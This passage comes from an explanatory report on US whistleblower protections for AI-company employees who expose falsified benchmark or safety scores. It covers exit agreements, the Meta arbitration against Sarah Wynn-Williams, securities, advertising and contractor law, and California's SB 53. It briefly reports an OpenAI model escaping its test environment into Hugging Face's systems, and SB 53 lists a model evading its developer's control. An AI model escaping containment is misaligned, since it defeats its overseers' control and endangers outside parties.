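This immunity applies to trade-secret claims, so an employer may still try to sue for breach of contract. The employee may also have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a case against an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer, because the court could not yet tell what he had taken or whether he would use it only to report wrongdoing. An engineer who copies a whole folder of model files to prove that one score is false would face the same difficulty.

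California law goes further on exit agreements. Under its Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, a separation agreement may not stop a worker from disclosing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace". This includes any conduct the worker reasonably believes is unlawful, and a non-disparagement clause must state that such disclosures are allowed. The Act does not limit the audience, so it can protect a conversation with a journalist. Companies may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. The Act grew out of concern about harassment and discrimination, and a company could argue that publishing a misleading table of results at launch is not an act "in the workplace".

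In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks federal labour law merely by offering ordinary employees severance terms that broadly forbid criticism or disclosure. The ruling rests on workers' right to act together over pay and working conditions, and a complaint about benchmark fraud may have little to do with those. The ruling also doesn't protect managers or supervisors, who may know best why a company published a particular score. A later Board can overturn it, so its protection is less secure than a statute's.

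California's SB 53 limits AI companies' use of contracts that would stop certain employees from reporting serious risks, and a federal bill also aimed at AI companies would prevent employees from waiving its protections.

### A sample clause

An exit agreement might contain a sentence like this invented one:

> The Employee shall not disclose any non-public information about the Company's models or their testing to any third party, or make any disparaging statement about the Company, without the Company's prior written consent.

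Suppose an engineer signed the agreement in California and knows that staff published a score of 70% for a model when their own logs showed 60%.

The clause cannot lawfully stop the engineer from telling the SEC that the company misled investors. Because it requires the company's consent first and makes no exception for the SEC, the company may itself be breaking Rule 21F-17. If the engineer goes to another agency, the trade-secret immunity still applies as long as the report is confidential and concerns a suspected violation of law. The company's contract claim would be weak, because courts are reluctant to enforce promises to hide lawbreaking from the authorities. But the engineer must be able to point to a law the company may have broken. This will usually be a law against deceiving investors or customers, because the federal definition of research misconduct excludes most privately funded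 tests.

The engineer can ask a lawyer for advice about reporting the false score, and can disclose trade secrets to the lawyer in confidence for that purpose. Describing the logs first and asking which documents to hand over is safer, because the outcome in *Unum* depended partly on how much the employee had taken.

**An external evaluator.** The confidentiality clause is much more effective here. An organisation that tests models is not a government official or, normally, the engineer's lawyer, so the federal immunity doesn't apply even if the organisation promises secrecy. California's exception for unlawful acts might help, but it doesn't cover trade secrets. If the company has already hired the evaluator and agreed to share its logs, the engineer may have consent to hand them over. Otherwise, the engineer could suggest that the evaluator rerun the benchmark on the public model, without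 revealing anything from the logs. A rerun would expose an invented score, but not one that the company inflated by training on the test questions.

If the engineer talks to a journalist, both halves of the clause apply. The engineer could rely on the California exception if the company probably broke the law, and could then describe the deception in general terms. Handing over the logs would be far riskier, because they may reveal how the model works. If the false score was misleading but not unlawful, the exception does not apply and the company could sue the engineer just for talking to the journalist.

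Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. A rival would learn almost nothing about how to build the model from the statement "Our own test gave 60%", but might learn a great deal from a list of training data. Disclosing the test result may still breach the contract, but it is less likely to bring the heavier penalties of trade-secret law.

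If the anonymous Llama 4 post came from a real employee, that person disclosed to the public, the audience for which whistleblowers have the least protection. The post described an internal suggestion to use test sets, which would be non-public information under a clause like this one, and it named no law that Meta might have broken.

### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta fired Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in August 2017, and she signed a severance agreement the following month. The agreement forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta and its officers, and required disputes to go to arbitration. Meta has stressed that she received $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Fortune (2026) reports that she now argues she signed under duress.

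In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta executives of sexual harassment and of courting the Chinese government. Meta filed for emergency arbitration on 7 March, four days before publication. She did not attend the hearing. Her lawyers at Selendy Gay say in their *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that Meta sent the notice to an email address she had not used for years.

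On 12 March the emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ordered her to stop promoting the book and criticising Meta, and to retract earlier critical comments as far as she could. Gowen found that Meta would probably win its contract claim and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order. Meta told KQED, a public broadcaster in California, that the book contained false accusations and that the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior". Meta did not need to prove any of this to obtain the order, because breach of a non-disparagement clause, unlike defamation, does not depend on falsehood. The writers' organisation PEN America pointed out that the order applied whether or not her allegations were true.

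Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the publisher, Macmillan, argued at the hearing that it had never agreed to arbitrate. Macmillan continued to sell the memoir despite the order, and the book became a bestseller. The order also did not keep Wynn-Williams from testifying to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025. A few days earlier, however, Gowen had suggested that she could not talk informally with legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. Someone who wanted to brief a legislator's staff about a falsified safety test could face the same objection.

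Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach, so sixteen breaches would cost her more than she received for signing. In March 2026 it also asked for $1,500 for each alleged violation of the emergency order at a series of public events. According to Selendy Gay's motion, the arbitrator now handling the main case then interpreted the order broadly, to mean that she would violate it by choosing to appear at an event where she should know that the book would be on sale and that her presence would probably encourage sales. In May 2026 she sat silently on stage at the Hay Festival in Wales while the other panellists talked, and Meta asked for further penalties over that appearance.

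On 25 June 2026 she asked a federal court in California to cancel the order and halt the arbitration. Her lawyers argue that an arbitrator may grant only what a court could, and that no court could constitutionally ban her speech before deciding whether the ban was justified. They also point out that the order left out an exception in her agreement for good-faith professional opinions. Meta replies that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she took the money. That is a reasonable argument for having an arbitrator hear the case, but a weaker one for an order broader than the contract she signed.

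Two of her other arguments would probably not help an engineer who exposed a false score. The first relies on a 2022 law that lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid forced arbitration. In October 2025 a federal judge in New York sent another former Meta employee's retaliation suit to arbitration because it did not allege sexual harassment, according to Mealey's *Meta's Motion To Compel Arbitration Granted In Civil Rights Act 'Retaliation' Suit* (2025). The second relies on Meta's past promises not to enforce such terms over harassment and other unlawful workplace conduct.

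Her lawyers also cite a July 2024 labour-board decision against a less restrictive clause in another Meta separation agreement. Labour law may give little help to a former director, since it excludes managers. TheWrap's *Meta Moves to Block Whistleblower From Promoting Memoir Alleging Sexual Harassment* predicted that the board would probably side with Meta under President Trump.

The federal court heard arguments over the order in August 2026, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. In late November, Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell lecture in London and said she could not discuss her own case. She argued that the public depends on AI insiders for warnings while courts enforce the contracts that silence them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026). On 4 December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged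 a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) described her as still living under the order. The emergency ruling, made almost 21 months earlier, had not decided whether anything in her book was false.

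## When United States law protects a report of false results

The United States has no general federal law that stops private companies from punishing employees who report wrongdoing. Congress has written protections into laws on particular subjects, such as investor fraud and government contracts, and some states have passed broader laws. These laws protect an engineer who reports a false benchmark score only if the score may be a violation they cover and the engineer reports it to the right person.

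Five laws cover most of the situations an AI employee is likely to meet.

| Law | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report | Time limit | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or an internal investigator | 180 days | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses, legal fees |
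| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Employees of any company | The SEC, in writing | Usually 6 years | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | No fixed list, but the report must be an effort to stop fraud on the government | 3 years | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses, legal fees |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | 3 years for most lawsuits | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
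| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A supervisor or a public body | 2 years | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |

All five can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong. Courts generally look at whether the employee really believed the accusation and whether someone with the same training and experience could reasonably have believed it. An engineer who has read the evaluation logs will usually have good grounds for the factual claims. The legal claim is harder to support, because the engineer normally has to believe that the company broke a law, and a misleading benchmark table may be bad science without being illegal.

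### When a false score is unlawful

The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids knowingly or recklessly making false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A false statement is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor or buyer. The Supreme Court set the test for investors in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which requires a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see the fact as significantly altering the total mix of available information.

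Suppose a company publishes a score of 70% when its logs show 60%, and its closest rival has 65%. The false score puts the company ahead of its rival, which could easily matter to someone choosing between the two. If the rival had 90%, the same ten points would matter much less. The company could also argue that investors look at revenue and ignore benchmarks. That argument is weak for a start-up whose main asset is its model, and stronger for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

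Omissions are harder to judge. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but half-truths can. A company that never mentions a benchmark on which its model did badly may only have kept silent. One that runs ten versions and publishes the best result as "the model's score" has probably told a half-truth. A company that knowingly publishes a contaminated score has probably told one too, since readers will assume the model can do as well on questions it has not seen.

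Rule 10b-5 also applies to unlisted companies. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put more than $42 million into the company. According to the charges, he told them that the app's AI could complete purchases without human help, when its true automation rate was effectively zero and contract workers were completing the purchases. Inflating a benchmark score in a pitch to investors would be a less extreme form of the same alleged conduct.

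The Federal Trade Commission Act separately protects customers from deceptive advertising, which is advertising likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it.

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado concerned the company's claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. In independent tests, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance if half the samples are AI-written. The FTC alleged that Workado had claimed to train the tool on varied material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model had been prepared only for academic writing. The final order required Workado to have reliable evidence for future claims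 and to notify customers, but did not impose a fine.

In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over a safety claim. The Dallas company sold hospitals software that summarised patients' conditions, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. (A hallucination is a statement the model has made up.) The state attorney general concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, but never published a measured rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises. The same remedy would suit AI benchmarks well, because undisclosed methods cause much of the trouble with published scores.

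An older dispute over Samsung phones is closer to what happened with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena. In 2013 the hardware site AnandTech found that one version of the Galaxy S4 recognised certain benchmark apps and let its graphics chip run at 532 megahertz while they were open. Other apps got at most 480, so the chip ran about 11% faster for the benchmarks. Buyers sued, and Samsung settled in 2019 without admitting fault. The parties valued the deal at $13.4 million, but only $2.8 million was cash, and much of the rest was the estimated worth of Samsung's promise to stop. The phones did achieve their scores, just as the experimental Maverick did win its votes, but the buyers complained that they could not get the same performance in normal use.

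An employee can use these cases to show that a false score can be illegal, but they do not provide protection, because the FTC Act has no whistleblower section. An engineer fired for reporting deceptive advertising has to find protection in another law, usually a state one.

### Listed companies and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its whistleblower section, reproduced in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, protects reports of mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, violations of SEC rules, and violations of any federal law on shareholder fraud. (OSHA, part of the Labor Department, receives complaints under this section.) A report to a supervisor is enough, and most people who find a suspicious score tell their manager first.

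A company that lies online to get customers' money may be committing wire fraud, even if its shareholders profit from the lie. It is disputed whether the Act protects an employee who reports such fraud. The Labor Department's review board read the Act broadly in *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), where two employees of a drug-testing company had reported falsified clinical-trial data. The board ruled that they did not need to allege fraud against shareholders or prove that the false data was material. It also ruled that the Act protects reports of violations that have not happened yet but are likely to. The case is about the closest precedent for a falsified AI evaluation, but federal courts don't have to follow the board, and some have read the Act more narrowly.

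The Act also overrides arbitration clauses, so an employee who signed one can still file a complaint with the Labor Department and, if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, take the case to a federal court and a jury. The employee also cannot sign these rights away in an exit agreement. The Act's weak point is its filing deadline of 180 days from the retaliation, or from when the employee learned of it, which someone who has just lost a job and is still looking for a lawyer can easily miss.

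To win, the employee must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision. The employer then escapes liability only if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. An employer with a genuine complaint about the employee's work must therefore show that the complaint would have led to dismissal anyway.

The leading case on this test concerns Trevor Murray, who wrote reports on commercial mortgage securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that they reflected his own views. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of the trading desk pressed him to make the reports more helpful to their business. Murray told his supervisor, who advised him to write what the business line wanted. The supervisor later recommended removing Murray from his position, despite recently giving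 him a strong performance review, and UBS fired him in February 2012.

A jury found in Murray's favour, but a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not required him to prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, so an employee does not have to show that the employer felt any hostility. A manager who likes an engineer but dismisses them because their complaint has made a product launch awkward can still have broken the law.

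Murray lost anyway. The trial judge had told jurors that his report could be a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. When the case returned to the Second Circuit, the court ruled in February 2025 that this instruction was too broad, because a report must help cause the dismissal. UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time on 24 November 2025, almost 14 years after UBS fired him.

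The Second Circuit's distinction is real but narrow. Its test requires that the complaint helped get this particular person fired, not just that complaining about benchmarks tends to get people fired. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025) reports Murray's argument that at least ten other appeals courts use the broader wording, and that the stricter test would make it harder to rely on evidence such as suspicious timing. The stricter test binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, has used the broader wording, so an engineer in San Francisco may have an easier case than a colleague in Manhattan.

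Sarbanes-Oxley covers publicly traded companies and a few unlisted ones that must file public reports because they have sold securities to the public. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft have been covered for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November, when it began trading on Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

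OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company filed confidential preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026. Altman said in September that the company would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*), and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A confidential filing does not bring a company under Sarbanes-Oxley, because the duty to publish regular reports starts only when a registration takes effect. If an OpenAI manager fired an engineer in December 2026 for complaining internally that a score would mislead investors, the engineer would have no claim under the Act, though an Anthropic engineer in the same position could have one.

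People who work for outside testing firms may also have some protection. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. Lower courts have since limited that ruling, generally to contractors whose work or wrongdoing is connected to fraud involving the listed company. If Anthropic's contractor fired a tester for reporting that Anthropic published a false score, the tester would have a plausible but uncertain claim.

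### Dodd-Frank and the SEC's awards

The Dodd-Frank Act covers private companies too, so it is the more useful federal law for an employee of OpenAI or a start-up. But its definition of a whistleblower, as printed by GovInfo, includes only people who give the SEC information about a securities violation.

Paul Somers reported suspected violations to senior managers at Digital Realty Trust, a company that owns data centres, and then lost his job. In February 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not told the SEC, as Fox Rothschild's *Justices Say Dodd-Frank’s Whistleblower Protections Cover Only Those Who Report to SEC* explains.

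Dodd-Frank can therefore protect an engineer only if they write to the SEC before the company retaliates. Suppose an engineer at a private company complains to a manager on Monday and the company fires them on Tuesday. Writing to the SEC on Wednesday is too late, but a report sent on Sunday could protect them even if Monday's internal complaint provoked the dismissal. The report must be in writing, as DiCello Levitt's *Employment Protections for SEC Whistleblowers* notes, so a phone call does not qualify. SEC Rule 21F-17 prevents a confidentiality agreement from blocking such a report.

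These rules reward employees for going to a regulator before giving the company a chance to fix the mistake, which is a strange incentive when many false scores are honest errors. An engineer who suspects a bug in the grading code would normally want to ask a colleague first. Sarbanes-Oxley can protect an engineer at a listed company who raises a reasonable suspicion of fraud with the right person. At a private company, no general federal law protects the engineer unless the problem involves government money or another specially protected subject.

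Dodd-Frank lets employees sue in federal court without going to the Labor Department. They usually have six years from the retaliation to sue, although the statute also has a three-year period that starts when the employee learns the relevant facts, and an absolute limit of ten years. It also provides for double back pay (statutory text in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2020). An engineer on $300,000 a year who wins after two years out of work could therefore claim $1.2 million plus interest, before any deduction for other earnings. But Dodd-Frank lacks Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on forced arbitration, and several courts have sent Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitrators. The statute also doesn't set out the contributing-factor test, so an employee may face a heavier burden of proof.

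If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC also pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of what it collects. The default is 30% when that would come to no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the claimant, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Two of the reasons for reducing an award could easily apply to an AI engineer. In 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay, and four because the claimant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. An engineer who ran the contaminated training job on a manager's orders, then waited until their shares had vested before reporting it, might have their award reduced for both reasons.

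Few people who send tips to the SEC receive an award. In the 2025 fiscal year, the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. It received about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Awards often come years after a tip, so dividing the year's awards by its tips would not give the odds of success.

Payments rose somewhat the following year. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, counts more than $88 million awarded to 25 people by August, plus two awards of undisclosed size. The headline is misleading, since those figures give an average of about $3.5 million, compared with $1.25 million in 2025. But nearly 90% of the money went to three people and 14 of the 25 received less than $500,000, so someone considering a report that would end their career can't count on a large award.

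### Fraud on the government

A company that uses a false score to sell a model to a federal agency may violate the False Claims Act. The Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or uses a false record to get such a claim paid, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The falsehood must also be material to payment. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this a demanding test and said that if the government keeps paying despite knowing the facts, that is strong evidence that the falsehood was not material.

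A false score in a launch table is therefore not enough by itself. The engineer's case is much stronger if the contract required at least 65% on a named benchmark, the model really scored 60%, and the company certified on an invoice that it had met the requirement. If the agency bought the model after running its own tests, the company could argue that nobody relied on the published score.

The retaliation section protects "efforts to stop" violations, which can include an internal complaint, and the employee does not have to file a lawsuit first. Proving the reason for the dismissal is difficult. Several appeals courts require the employee to show that the company would not have fired them if they had not made the report, which is harder than showing that the report contributed.

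An employee can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. The lawsuit starts under seal while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. If it does, the employee normally gets 15% to 25% of the recovery; if the employee continues alone, the share is 25% to 30%. If a false score led an agency to overpay by $2 million, the Act would triple the damages to $6 million. An employee whose case the government took over could then receive between $900,000 and $1.5 million, plus a share of any extra penalties. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that such lawsuits are unconstitutional, contradicting several appeals courts, but the ban on retaliation does not depend on whether they are constitutional.

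Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code often better suits someone who only wants to report the problem. It protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who reasonably believe they have evidence of gross mismanagement, a danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law related to the contract or grant. They can report it to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, the agency's inspector general or several other officials, and they have three years to complain of retaliation. The statute uses the contributing-factor test. It may not cover employees of companies that work for intelligence agencies.

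### California and New York

California's Labor Code 1102.5 is the most important law for many AI employees because so many of them work there. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has violated any federal, state or local law or regulation, including the FTC Act, Rule 10b-5 and California's ban on false advertising. It applies whether or not the company is listed, and a report to a manager is enough. This closes much of the gap that *Digital Realty* left for employees of private companies.

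The burden of proof also favours the whistleblower, because of a case that Wallen Lawson brought against his former employer, the paint manufacturer PPG Architectural Finishes. Lawson alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to colours that customers had not ordered, so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. He refused to take part and made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics line. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance.

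In *Lawson v. PPG* (2022), the California Supreme Court decided that Lawson did not have to show that PPG's explanation for dismissing him was a pretext. A federal judge had ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown this. According to California Workplace Law Blog, section 1102.6 of the state's Labor Code governs these whistleblower retaliation claims. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, the employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An engineer whose performance had slipped could still win if the company would have kept them on had they not made the report.

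California also protects employees who refuse to do something illegal, which could apply to an engineer told to add test questions to the training data. But in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeals court held that someone who relies on a refusal must show that the activity would actually have broken the law. Reporting the instruction is safer than just refusing it, because a report is protected if the employee reasonably believed the activity was illegal, even if that belief was mistaken.

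The law covers employees but not contractors, whom AI companies often use for safety evaluations, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so by itself it did not protect someone who warned of a danger that no law prohibited. SB 53 has since extended protection to some employees who report catastrophic risks from AI. LawAI calls the state's penalty for retaliation, up to $10,000, meagre for companies of this size, but an employee's own claim for lost pay and other damages could cost the company far more.

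New York's section 740 is broader on both points. Since January 2022 it has covered former employees and individual contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. A report of a hidden test result showing that a model gives dangerous medical advice could qualify. A report of an inflated coding score usually would not, unless the employee reasonably believed the score amounted to false advertising or fraud.

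Section 740 normally requires New York employees to make a good-faith effort to warn the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence. This requirement is hard to combine with Dodd-Frank, which protects only people who have already gone to the SEC. An engineer at a private New York company who wants both protections should probably warn the employer and report to the SEC at almost the same time, and ask a lawyer which to do first. Section 740 lacks California's special burden on the employer, but it allows punitive damages for wilful, malicious or wanton retaliation.

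None of the five laws clearly protects an employee who goes first to a journalist or posts the accusation online.

### One false score at four employers

Imagine that the same engineer finds the same false score, 70% in public and 60% in the logs, at four different employers.

| Employer | What the score may violate | Best federal protection | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company | Securities law; advertising law | Sarbanes-Oxley, for a report to a manager or the SEC | Showing a reasonable belief that it was fraud; the 180-day deadline |
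| Private company raising money | Securities law, if investors saw the score | Dodd-Frank, for a written report to the SEC | No Dodd-Frank protection for a report to a manager alone |
| Government contractor | False Claims Act, if the score affected payment | False Claims Act or section 4712, for an internal or official report | Connecting the score to the contract |
| Private laboratory releasing a free model | Possibly advertising law | Often none | The score may be false without being unlawful |

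California law could protect an internal report in the first three rows if the engineer reasonably suspects a violation. Protection in the fourth row depends on why the laboratory gave the model away. If the free model advertises a paid version, customers may choose the paid one because of the false score, and the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. If the laboratory is about to raise money, the case belongs in the second row. A federally funded laboratory may come under both section 4712 and the federal research misconduct policy. But if the laboratory has no customers, investors or public money, its engineer may have no law to cite, even if thousands of developers choose the model because of its score.

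Protection also depends on the type of test. If the false figure came from a safety evaluation, New York's public-danger provision could apply to all four employers, including the free laboratory.

The most troubling case is a private company seeking investment. A false score can help a young company that needs money the most, and an engineer who raises the problem with a manager there has the least federal protection. The engineer can report to the SEC, but that is a big step for someone who may only suspect a mistake.

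### A Meta employee in April 2025

Meta was a listed company when it released Llama 4, so Sarbanes-Oxley covered its staff. If whoever wrote the anonymous post was a real employee and told a supervisor that mixing test sets into post-training would deceive investors, the report went to someone the Act allows as a recipient. Under *Sylvester*, it would not matter that leaders had only suggested the plan, as long as the employee reasonably thought they were likely to carry it out.

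Meta's best defence would have been that no reasonable person could see the scores as shareholder fraud, because Llama 4 was free to download and advertising brought in nearly all of Meta's revenue. The employee could have replied that Meta had told investors in January 2025 to expect capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion that year, partly to support its work on generative AI. Evidence that its main model had fallen behind would help investors judge whether Meta was spending that money well. This argument is reasonable, but a court might still find the link between one benchmark table and the share price too remote.

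California law would have been simpler for an employee based there, because the suspected violation could be false advertising. The experimental version of Maverick would have been a better example than the alleged use of test sets, because Meta's own documentation proved that it had switched versions. Meta would have replied that it had disclosed the switch. The FTC's general position is that fine print does not correct a misleading headline, but it is less clear that the score affected what customers bought.

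The author mentions a resignation but no clear complaint to a manager or an agency, and doesn't say that Meta punished anyone. A post on a public forum is not a protected report under either law. An employee who resigns in protest generally has no retaliation claim unless conditions had become so intolerable that the law treats the resignation as a constructive dismissal.

Dodd-Frank would have applied only if the employee had written to the SEC before any retaliation. If the author had a Sarbanes-Oxley claim that arose on 6 April 2025, the day after the release, the filing deadline was 3 October, three months before LeCun's interview about the results appeared. California's three-year limit would allow a lawsuit until April 2028.

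## Laws and bills written for AI employees in the United States

An employee who objected to Meta's testing in April 2025 had to rely on laws written for other industries or for workplaces in general. That September, California adopted SB 53, which regulates the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Since January 2026, the law has required these companies to publish information about severe risks, forbidden them to lie about those risks, and protected some employees who report such risks. Members of Congress have proposed wider protection, but Congress had not enacted it by early December 2026.

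### Who counts under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach this threshold in about 116 days. A frontier developer is "large" and has extra duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

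In January 2026 the legal research group LawAI could identify only two frontier developers under SB 53 from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as a large one. Meta was not on the list, so the law might not have helped a Llama 4 engineer even if it had been in force at the time. The list has probably grown since.

The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths after someone steals a model, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that the definition could be read to cover anyone who works on information security, or only the few safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A tester who measures whether a model could help build a weapon should qualify on either reading, but an engineer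 who works on a coding product probably won't.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
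2. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Information that people can easily find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in the value of a company's shares. LawAI objects that an employee can rarely calculate such a risk in advance, and that a danger to 49 people falls below the threshold. A model that killed hundreds in separate accidents might also fall outside the definition, because no single incident would reach the threshold.

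*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The threshold is so high that an employee who had foreseen the escape might have struggled to show that it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

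### What a covered employee can report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's own rules on publication and honesty. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

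A frontier developer may not make, sign or enforce a contract that prevents these reports. It also may not sign a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by Labor Code 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. If a frontier developer asked a safety evaluator to sign the sample clause discussed earlier, which forbids any disclosure without the company's consent, the contract would probably be illegal even before the company tried to enforce it.

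Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report these matters anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done. It must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom that report accuses of wrongdoing.

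Under SB 53, an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous channel, but must have reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. LawAI notes that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and their job, and have no claim under SB 53. An evaluator who has only a hunch that a colleague altered a result would be safer checking the logs before reporting it.

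Lawsuits under SB 53 use the same contributing-factor test as Sarbanes-Oxley and California's general law. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to report. An appeal does not suspend the order. This could matter a great deal because whistleblower cases can be long; Trevor Murray's case against UBS lasted almost 14 years. The court may also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

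### The ban on false safety statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about the catastrophic risks their models pose or the steps they take to control them. The ban applies to all frontier developers, although LawAI describes it as applying only to large ones.

Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. They must follow it and may not make materially false statements about whether they have done so.

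The penalty under SB 53 is up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers do not face the penalty. It is still illegal for them to lie about catastrophic risk, and their employees can report such lies.

The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a fault in the testing software might cut off a model's answers and make the model appear unable to help with a weapon. If the company ran sensible checks and missed the fault, its published result would be wrong but probably lawful. If an evaluator had shown managers the cut-off answers before publication, the company would find it much harder to argue that the statement was reasonable. An internal report can therefore weaken the company's legal defence even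 if managers ignore it.

The exception protects the company from liability but doesn't remove the employee's protection, which depends on whether the employee had reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

Leaving out a bad result can also violate SB 53. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so a missing description of a weapons test isn't necessarily evidence of a cover-up. But it must normally explain what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the removed information for five years, so an investigator could compare the published version with the original.

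### Three falsified results

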